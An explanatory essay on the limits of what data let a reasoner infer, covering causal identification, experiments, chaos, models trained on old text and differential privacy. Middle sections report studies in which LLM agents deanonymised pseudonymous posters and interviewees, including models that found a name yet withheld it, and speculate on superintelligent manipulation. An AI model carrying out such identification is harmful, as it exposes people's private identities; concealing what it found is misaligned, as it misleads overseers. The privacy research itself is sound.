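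Suppose a program draws balls whose size and brightness vary independently. One ball is at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 1 and 0 standard deviations above the average. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which is the 76th percentile on each of two new scales. We can do the same for every ball. The new scales are also independent, because rotating a pair of independent bell curves doesn't change their joint distribution. A second program could pick a value on each new scale, rotate back and draw the ball. Both programs produce the same distribution of images, but each new scale mixes size with brightness. No method can determine from the images alone which program made them, or which pair of factors is the original one.

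*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but that real images may have structure that leads a method to the intended factors. A later version of the original paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the proof covers only factors that are independent of each other, although its authors expect a similar result for dependent factors. In practice, a method may well find size and brightness because its built-in preferences happen to suit the images, but someone needs labelled examples to check that they do. Explanations of what a neural network computes can be ambiguous in a similar way.

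### Bounds instead of an answer

Data that cannot determine a quantity may still rule out some of its values. The economist Charles Manski developed this idea, called partial identification, starting around 1990. For an outcome with only two values, such as survival or death, it gives limits on a treatment's effect without assuming anything about who gets treated.

In the example of the imaginary drug, 29% of patients take it, and 21.5% of all patients take it and survive. Nobody knows how the other 71% would have fared with the drug. If all of them would have died, 21.5% of patients would survive under universal treatment, and if all of them would have lived, 92.5% would. By the same reasoning, between 22.7% and 51.7% would survive if nobody took the drug. Combining the extremes gives the limits on the average effect:

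- worst case: 21.5% − 51.7% = −30.2 percentage points
- best case: 92.5% − 22.7% = +69.8 percentage points

The range is exactly 100 points wide for any such data, because the uncertainty about universal treatment equals the share of patients who went untreated, the uncertainty about no treatment equals the share who were treated, and the two shares add to 100%. Before seeing any data, the effect could have been anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the data halve the range. They rule out, for example, that treating everyone would cause 40 more deaths per 100 patients than treating no one. But the range always includes zero, so without further assumptions the data cannot establish whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

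The true effect here is −15 points, so a researcher who assumed that the drug never harms anyone would narrow the range to between 0 and +69.8 points and wrongly exclude the true value. The limits also depend on the outcome being bounded. In the example of X and Y, Y can be any number, so a hidden common cause leaves no limits. Researchers can derive similar bounds on how an AI agent would act in untested conditions.

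### What experiments settle

A randomised experiment replaces whatever normally determines a variable with something like a coin toss. Hidden causes then no longer affect that variable, so if the variable still correlates with an outcome, it must influence that outcome. If researchers gave the imaginary drug to randomly chosen patients, they would find survival rates of 25% with it and 40% without it, whether or not they recorded blood pressure.

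The same approach separates the first two hypotheses about X and Y. Suppose someone sets X to 2 in 20 trials and concludes that X causes Y if Y averages more than 0.5. This rule is wrong less than 2% of the time under either hypothesis, while a reasoner with a billion passive observations could only guess. But randomising X also hides whatever normally influences X. If Y averages about 0, either Y causes X or a hidden variable causes both, and finding out which takes a second experiment, on Y.

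Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among N variables. If each experiment randomises only one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments. If each experiment can randomise any number at once, about log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

One way to achieve this with eight variables is to number them in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. That experiment shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. If it doesn't, the arrow may point the other way, or there may be no arrow. A fourth round, without interventions,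 shows whether the two are linked at all.

These counts assume that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence exactly, and that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased sampling. A hidden common cause could link two variables in the fourth round even though neither affects the other, and the method would then report an arrow that doesn't exist. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures how far beyond the recorded data one has to go to tell apart models that agree on all of it.

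Some questions stay open whatever experiments we run. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. Perhaps the same half would survive either way, and the treatment makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps half survive only with the treatment, and the other half only without it. Both hypotheses fit the trial, but if a patient took the treatment and died, the first implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second that the treatment was fatal. A larger trial wouldn't help, because nobody can both take the treatment and not take it. This is the gap between doing and imagining in the causal hierarchy, and experiments can close it only in special cases, such as when everyone survives with the treatment and no one survives without it.

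### Agents that cope with other people's interventions

A learner that never experiments may still have to act in a world that others have changed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that must make a decision after someone has changed its environment. The agent knows what was changed but can't retrain. Its regret is the gap between the best possible average payoff and its own.

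They prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent with no regret under a sufficiently large set of alterations must have learned the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. An agent with small but nonzero regret must have learned an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose someone makes one alteration with probability *p* and a different one otherwise. As *p* rises, the best decision may switch from one option to another. Both options have the same expected payoff at the switching point, which gives an equation about the environment. Enough of these equations determine which variables affect which, and how strongly. Richens and Everitt also recovered approximate causal models from simulated agents in this way.

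The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decisions must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. The second condition excludes, for example, a robot that moves objects around, though Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such cases.

If the training data don't identify the causal model, therefore, no learner can be robust to all of these alterations, however capable it is. Suppose a learner has seen only passive records of X and Y and must predict the average of Y after someone sets X to 2. The right answer is 1 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. The smallest error the learner can guarantee is 0.5, which it gets by predicting 0.5.

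But a learner can also get the missing information from interventions that others carried out. If its data include values of X from after someone altered Y, a shift in those values shows that Y affects X. Similarly, an AI system can learn about an intervention by reading the report of a randomised trial.

### When choosing the data doesn't help

According to an announcement from the University of Cambridge, even the most powerful AI can't reliably solve some problems, no matter how much data it has. The proof, in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), covers only systems that follow a fixed rule from one moment to the next. The learner may choose states one after another and measure, as accurately as it likes, which state comes next. It must find the system's Koopman spectrum, which roughly describes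 how fast measurements of the system oscillate, grow or fade.

For some broad classes of systems, no method whose answers simply improve as the data grow can guarantee more than a 50% chance of converging on the right spectrum for every system in the class, whatever kind of computer runs it. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that half of all real systems are impossible to learn.

For each method, the proof constructs a system on which that method fails. Whenever the method gets close to an answer, the construction changes the system in places the method has not yet measured, so that all earlier measurements still fit but the spectrum is very different. Repeating this forever produces a single system on which the method keeps switching between answers.

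A simpler problem has the same structure. Suppose a learner reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to say whether it contains infinitely many 1s. An adversary can supply 1s until the learner says "yes", then 0s until it says "no", and so on. Either the learner keeps changing its answer forever, or it settles on one and the adversary repeats the same digit forever, which makes that answer wrong.

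The complete sequence settles the answer here, so unlike the effect of X on Y, it is not underdetermined in Koopmans's sense. The same is true of the Koopman spectrum, where Colbrook and colleagues require from the start that the complete set of measurements determines the answer. But any finite number of measurements leaves it open, and the learner can't tell when it has seen enough. They show that taking two or three limits in succession does give the right spectrum, though nobody can carry out such a procedure in full. For the sequence, it would mean waiting forever to see whether there is at least one 1, then waiting forever again for at least two, and so on.

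A single method can converge and give error bounds if the learner knows in advance how sharply the rule can vary between neighbouring states, and that the system preserves volume, as an idealised frictionless system does. Colbrook and colleagues used their methods to forecast Arctic sea ice. The methods trained in less than a second on a laptop and did better than IceNet, a deep-learning model, for forecasts more than a month ahead.

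This proof already covers learners that choose their own measurements, so being able to experiment doesn't weaken it. But the proof about X and Y assumes that the reasoner only observes, so it no longer applies once the reasoner can set X. Anyone who relies on passive data to keep a causal fact from an adversary or an AI system therefore has to make sure that the adversary or system can't run the relevant experiment or read about someone else's.

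## Why is it not enough that nobody has managed the inference?

The failure of many skilled people to infer something does not prove that nobody can, because the success rate of the best method so far is only a lower limit on what is possible. Establishing an upper limit requires a proof. Without one, that method may fall far short of what is possible, as the best methods did during the years when codebreakers could not read the Venona messages. People also make the opposite mistake and assume that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner could infer almost anything from almost any data.

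### Anonymity that depended on effort

Many people write online under pseudonyms, and until recently few had reason to worry that a stranger would identify them from their posts. Yet singling out one of 8 billion people takes only about 33 bits of information, and a few small facts can be enough. A US postcode, a birth date and a gender allow more than two billion combinations, several times the country's population, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that these three facts identify 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film site. Such attacks needed data organized in tables. With ordinary text, a skilled investigator had to do much of the work by hand, which was worthwhile only for important targets.

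In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this work. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site about technology, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

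A second experiment compared several methods of matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles at a precision of 99%. An adaptation of the Netflix attack had a recall of 0.1%, meaning it found one person in a thousand. Using a language model to summarise the posts and then searching for the most similar profile raised recall to 4.4%. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates, recall rose to 45.1%. The posts and profiles were the same each time, so they already contained the information that the weaker methods had missed. As Lermen and colleagues point out, the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a much lower cost.

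These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical user, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile may not care much about anonymity. On a harder task, matching the same person's posts across different film communities on Reddit, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%, up from zero. This doesn't show that the other 97% are safe. Their posts may not contain enough information, or the method may have failed to use it, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

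Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, had the same difficulty with 1,250 anonymised interviews published by the AI company Anthropic. They verified 43 matches with real people, but without a list of correct answers they couldn't tell how many of the other interviewees were identifiable. So they had a language model write 822 similar interviews, based on public information about people who had described themselves on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. They then asked AI models, in fifteen configurations, to identify the interviewees. The five best configurations were right 47.0% to 48.3% of the time. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

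The standard way to protect such a text is to mask the names in it. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that attackers had identified, and 85.3% of them were still identified by at least one attacker. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Instructions to respect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search, so a refusal to answer is weak evidence that the model could not infer the answer.

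An interview that identifies nobody by itself may still identify its subject when combined with a web page, just as Alice's output reveals her secret to anyone who has seen the coin toss. Someone who releases an anonymised text can't know what other information people have, or what the subject will publish next year. A guarantee against every attacker therefore has to limit what the release adds to anything the attacker might already know, as differential privacy does.

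### What can three frames of a falling apple reveal?

The best-known case for the opposite view, that intelligence can make up for very scarce data, is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, about 4.2 million bits in a month and a half. Humanity, which is much cleverer in the story than in reality, works out that the bits form a picture of a world with different physics. It learns more from later pictures and eventually outwits the senders. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

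Yudkowsky accepts that data limit inference. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. He argues that this limit is much higher than people imagine. Three uncompressed frames of a falling apple from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits, while the equations of general relativity fit on one line, so the number of bits doesn't rule out inferring the equations from the frames. But most of those bits describe things like the apple's colour, and the bits help to choose between two laws of physics only if the laws predict different frames.

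A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this inference in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The frames show the apple accelerating downwards, but that doesn't establish that masses attract each other, because the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship.

Newton's theory predicts that two apples in view attract each other, but far too weakly to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds because of it. (titotal's figure is more than ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Even a vast number of videos might not help, because air flowing around the apples could also draw them slightly together, and the videos wouldn't show which pull was gravity.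 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a heavy lead ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

General relativity is even harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, it changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. After the apple falls one metre, its positions predicted by the two theories differ by about a billionth of a metre, or a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre.

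Le Cam's bound turns this into a proof for a particular camera. Suppose a thousand pixels lie along the apple's edge, and moving the edge by one pixel would change the brightness of each by 250 times the camera's random noise. Suppose also that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from pixel to pixel. A reasoner who starts with even odds and knows everything else about the scene can then pick the right theory from that frame at most 50.2% of the time. A reasoner who doesn't know the exact strength of gravity will do even worse, because a tiny change in it would shift the apple by the same amount.

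titotal's essay includes pictures of an apple and a field of grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong. An animator can make the same pictures in a world with any laws of physics, so the pictures can't determine the laws without some assumption about where they came from.

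The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the frames would make the correct theory probable, and the arguments above refute that. The weaker claim, that a superintelligence would be considering the theory, may well be true. But inventing a hypothesis doesn't require evidence, and as Yudkowsky notes, Riemann had already invented the geometry that Einstein later used.

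How much probability the hypothesis deserves is a separate question. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. If two theories predict the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds between them, which are set by this preference for simplicity. titotal argues that simplicity favours a constant downward pull over an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Even in Yudkowsky's story, brilliant people work on the first picture for years and still have two theories of it. They can discard one only when a second picture arrives.

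### Inferences that take too long

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, also argues that the frames hold too little information. It adds that even if they held enough, a reasoner would need many steps to get from them to a theory of gravity, and each step takes time. A reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that it learned earlier or that its designers built in, and that knowledge also had to come from somewhere.

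The first objection is about an information barrier and the second is about a computational one. The essay doesn't prove that the computational barrier exists. Its author writes only that there are "probably mathematical limits" to the speed of learning, and allows that the number of steps might be quite small.

The essay's example shows how easily people misjudge computational barriers. It says that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take powerful computers longer than the lifetime of the universe. This is true of trying every route, since there are about 10^372 of them. But in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved that no other was shorter, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them one by one. There may still be sets of cities that no fast method can solve, but the number of possible routes doesn't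 prove it.

### Predictions that chaos rules out

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that some predictions are beyond any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so measurements made now will soon contain almost no information about the system's exact state.

A simple case allows a complete proof. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Suppose the digits were chosen by fair coin tosses and a reasoner knows the first 20. It still knows the first digit after 19 steps, but after 20 the first digit is one it never saw, so it can only guess. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely reveals about ten more digits, which lets the reasoner predict only about ten more steps. Heninger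 and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns. The reasoner can still predict that about half of all first digits will be 1, and the statistics of many other chaotic systems are predictable in the same way.

Real systems are harder to analyse. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. That figure describes existing simulations, and better measurements and models could extend it. But however good the measurements, quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. If a system amplifies this uncertainty until it affects visible events, nobody can predict those events beyond a certain time. Proving such a limit for a real system requires showing that the amplification continues all the way up from the atomic scale.

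Nobody has shown that chaos limits how well the human brain can be predicted. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and it isn't known which dominates in the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is a conjecture, and even if they are right about prediction, the conclusion about manipulation may not follow. The limit applies to forecasts from a single set of measurements, but a manipulator who watches how a person reacts keeps getting new measurements and can adjust.

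### Models trained only on old text

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein's success shows that a person could reach the theory with the evidence of the time, which included an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859.

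Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Hiding the names of theories isn't enough either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern model had to say which of two rival accounts of the same evidence was a reinterpretation of existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names. With the names disguised, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, but it still scored 100% on relativity because it could recognize the theory from the algebra alone.

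Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text dating from 1700 to 1913.

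Later facts get into such models in many ways. Libraries record wrong dates for some documents, and new editions of old books contain modern introductions and footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so Levine and colleagues avoided it. They also filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their texts, but they don't claim to have eliminated leakage. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Developers who filter dangerous facts out of a modern model's training data face a similar problem.

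Both teams checked their models by measuring the probability each model assigns to short descriptions of historical events. On average, the models assign lower probability to events from after the cutoff, while a modern model shows no such clear change. But an average can hide individual leaks, as it does with talkie.

Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question about general relativity, but they report an easier test of invention. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only some, and the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie correctly wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

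Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closer to running Hassabis's test with a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model mostly failed. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but didn't develop the idea.

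It is hard to know how much credit even this near-hit deserves. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of Hla's model was trained on some text from after 1900, and a separate version leaves that text out. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to explain why the photoelectric effect and similar observations contradict older physics. If the grader knows modern physics, each pass or fail can give the model up to one bit of information about it. The choice of questions is also a hint about which of the many puzzles of nineteenth-century physics turned out to matter.

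A failure would also be ambiguous, because a model might miss general relativity due to poor transcriptions of the old texts. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones. AI models can also fail when the data are good enough. 张 describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different wrong law for each system. Newton found the right law with the help of Kepler's description of how real planets move.

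*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that observations in Einstein's day were too scarce for induction, meaning generalisation from many examples. It claims that Einstein instead had to leap to new axioms, and that language models lack the mechanism to do this. The paper doesn't prove that the observations contained too little information to infer Einstein's theory. Since Einstein did find it, the paper shows at most that present models lack a skill other systems might have.

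Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) prove limits on discovery, under certain assumptions, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The limits apply to statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If none of these has more than a 50% chance of being true given the data, a model that proposes them will average at most one discovery for every false statement. If the maximum is 10%, it will average at most one for every nine. A better model can choose the most plausible candidates, but it can't raise their chance of being true given the data.

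A second theorem limits how often a model makes discoveries, based on the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. A larger share suggests that more facts remain unseen, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones. If the share is 20% and no candidate has more than a 50% chance of being true, a model proposes a discovery at most about 10% of the time. The theorem assumes a very large training set and a well-calibrated model, roughly one that assigns statements accurate probabilities. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once.

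These theorems don't answer Hassabis's question, because nobody knows what the corresponding probabilities were for physics in 1911. They also apply only to what a model proposes from its training data, and a system that tests its proposals in a laboratory gets new data. In mathematics, a system may not need new data. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, but the axioms already determined the answer and the obstacle was computational.

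*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws as well as on historical text. An artificial world has no later textbooks to leak into the training data. Its designer also knows the true law and can check in advance whether rival laws would produce the same observations. If none would, a system that fails to find the law has missed something that was in the data.

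## What does differential privacy guarantee against an adversary of unlimited ability?

Anyone who publishes statistics about people, like anyone who publishes anonymised interviews, can't know what else an attacker has read or will read. Differential privacy avoids this problem by restricting the procedure that produces the statistics and assuming nothing about the attacker. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed it in 2006. It lets a little information about each person leak, but limits how much, regardless of what the attacker knows or how much it can compute.

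### A survey with noisy answers

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. This method, called randomised response, is equivalent to Alice's coin with a 75/25 bias. An evader is three times as likely to say "yes" as a non-evader, so the likelihood ratio is 3. An adversary who was 50% sure that Bob is an evader can become at most 75% sure after seeing his answer, and one who was 10% sure, at most 25%.

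The survey can still estimate how common tax evasion is. If 30% of 10,000 people have evaded tax, about three quarters of the evaders and a quarter of the others will say "yes", which is about 40% of everyone. The researcher subtracts 25 percentage points and doubles the result, which gives 30%, typically to within about one point.

Differential privacy generalises this limit on the likelihood ratio. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two databases *x* and *y* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs:

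Pr[output from *x* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from *y* is in *S*]

Randomised response has an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1. If epsilon were 0, changing one record would not affect the probabilities of the outputs. Since one can turn any database into any other by changing one record at a time, the output would reveal nothing about the database. This would be perfect secrecy, but it would make the statistics useless.

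An organisation that already holds the true records can add noise to the statistic instead of to each answer. To publish how many people have a disease, it can add noise to the count, with a probability density that falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. One record changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the density of any published value by at most that factor. With an epsilon of 0.5, the published count is off by two people on average, whether the database covers a hundred people or a million. The guarantee covers only what the organisation publishes, so it doesn't help if someone steals the records.

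Approximate differential privacy adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows rare failures. Delta has to be tiny because a procedure that publishes the whole database with probability delta, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the definition even with an epsilon of 0. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), people often misinterpret delta as the probability that the limit set by epsilon fails.

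Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, correct this mistake with the example of a manager who receives a noisy count of the employees who feel unsupported. The manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee complained. If epsilon is 0.1 and delta is 0, the manager's belief after seeing the count must lie between 48% and 52%. If delta is one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues prove only that the belief stays in that range with a probability of at least 99%, rather than the 99.99999% one might expect.

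### Why the adversary's ability doesn't matter

Let *f* be anything that an adversary does with the output, such as running a statistical analysis or giving it to an AI system. Suppose first that *f* involves no random choices. For any set *T* of conclusions, let *S* be the set of outputs from which *f* reaches a conclusion in *T*. Then:

Pr[conclusion from *x* is in *T*] = Pr[output from *x* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from *y* is in *S*] = e^ε × Pr[conclusion from *y* is in *T*]

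If *f* involves random choices, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average. The conclusions are therefore as private as the output. The only condition is that *f* doesn't use the database again. It can use anything else, including facts that nobody knew when the organisation published the statistics.

Unlike removing names, differential privacy sets a limit that no method can exceed, and anyone can calculate that limit before any attack has been invented. When Lermen and colleagues replaced an older matching method with a language model, they identified far more people from the same posts. A better method can also get more out of a differentially private output, but only up to the limit.

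### Repeated releases and groups of records

Two data releases can together reveal private information that neither reveals alone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hospitals that publish patient records without names and with only rough ages and postcodes. Alice's employer knows her age (28), her address and that she visited both hospitals. Four records from the first hospital and six from the second could be hers. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has it.

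The epsilons of separate differentially private releases add up. If each release uses fresh noise, the probabilities of their outputs multiply, so one record can change the probability of a pair of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). This holds even if the adversary chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first. If Bob answers the tax question twice with fresh randomness and says "yes" both times, the likelihood ratio is 9, and an adversary who started at 50% becomes 90% sure that his true answer is "yes".

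For many releases, adding the epsilons overstates the privacy loss, because the noise will rarely help the adversary every time. A rule called advanced composition accounts for this in exchange for a small delta. A hundred releases with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 10 by addition, but about 6.3 by advanced composition if delta is one in a million.

The guarantee also weakens for groups. Each changed record can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, so a group of *k* records has an epsilon of *k* × ε. It therefore matters what counts as one record. Kazan and colleagues note that organisations often protect either all of a user's data or only a single day of it. If the epsilon for a day is 0.1, simple addition gives someone who uses the service every day for a year an epsilon of 36.5, which is practically no protection.

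### How well can an adversary test a guess?

Suppose an adversary knows every record except Bob's and wants to test whether he has a disease. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that the test says "yes" if he doesn't have it, and its power is the probability that the test says "yes" if he does. The outputs for which the test says "yes" form a set, so the definition applies directly:

power ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

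A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a power of at most 13.6% if epsilon is 1, and at most 36.9% if epsilon is 2. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the power of such tests.

If epsilon is 3 or more, this formula allows a power above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the test. Applying the definition to the outputs that the test classifies as "no" gives a second limit. The test misses a real case with probability at least e^−ε × (1 − false-alarm rate). The last column of the table uses whichever limit is stricter.

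| Epsilon | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1% belief can rise to | Highest power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.996% |

For yes/no questions, an epsilon of 10 guarantees almost nothing. Yet machine-learning developers widely aim for an epsilon of 10 or less. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) reports this practice and gives bounds showing that such a guarantee can still be useful if the secret is hard to guess. Suppose Bob's record is one of a million equally likely numbers. With an epsilon of 10, the adversary's chance of guessing it can rise from one in a million to at most about 2.2%.

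### Beliefs with and without one record

The table's limits on belief assume that the other records contain no information about Bob, or that the adversary already knows them. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) proves a guarantee that holds for any prior beliefs about the whole database, including the belief that Bob's record resembles his neighbours'. The guarantee formalises an idea of Dwork and McSherry.

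The guarantee compares two cases, one in which the procedure uses Bob's real record and one in which it replaces his record with a fixed default value. The adversary sees the same output in both cases and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. According to the theorem, the total variation distance between the two resulting sets of beliefs is at most e^ε − 1. So the adversary would have reached nearly the same conclusions about Bob without his data.

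The printed proof doesn't establish this constant, because it starts from a procedure with only half the epsilon. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the output appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and Bob's record can change each by a factor of e^(ε/2). The adversary's beliefs can therefore change by a factor of e^ε, which gives the distance e^ε − 1. For a procedure with the full epsilon, the same steps give the weaker limit e^(2ε) − 1. If epsilon is 0.1, this limit is 22 percentage points instead of the 10.5 in the theorem. The 2014 journal version has the same mismatch.

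The theorem is still true, and a different argument gives a stricter limit. Take any claim about the database, such as "Bob is ill". Using Bob's real record changes the probability of the output by at most a factor of e^ε, whether the claim is true or false. The odds of the claim therefore change by at most a factor of e^(2ε), which can't move its probability by more than (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This is always less than the theorem's limit of e^ε − 1. If epsilon is 0.1, the stricter limit is 5 percentage points. If epsilon is 1, the theorem's limit is above 100 points and so doesn't restrict anything, but the stricter limit is 46.

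For approximate differential privacy, Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the guarantee is meaningful if delta is less than about ε²/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. With a million records and an ε of 0.1, delta should be below about one in a hundred million.

### What the statistics can still reveal about someone

Differential privacy limits what an adversary learns from the use of a person's record, but the adversary may still learn a great deal about that person from everyone else's records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes lung disease. An insurance company that didn't know this then raises Alice's premium because she smokes. The study has harmed Alice, but it would have done so even if she hadn't taken part.

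An older standard, proposed by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, would have ruled this out. It counts a release as a disclosure if anyone can use it to determine a person's record more accurately than they could without it (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*). Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet such a standard against every possible adversary.

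An adversary with side information can learn a secret from an otherwise harmless statistic. Suppose an adversary thinks it equally likely that the average wage in a town is above or below $40,000. A colleague of Alice's tells the adversary that either she is ill and the average is above $40,000, or she is well and the average is below it. Because the adversary considers both averages equally likely, this remark alone reveals nothing about her health. Once a wage survey shows that the average is $45,000, the adversary knows that she is ill, even if the survey is differentially private and Alice did not take part.

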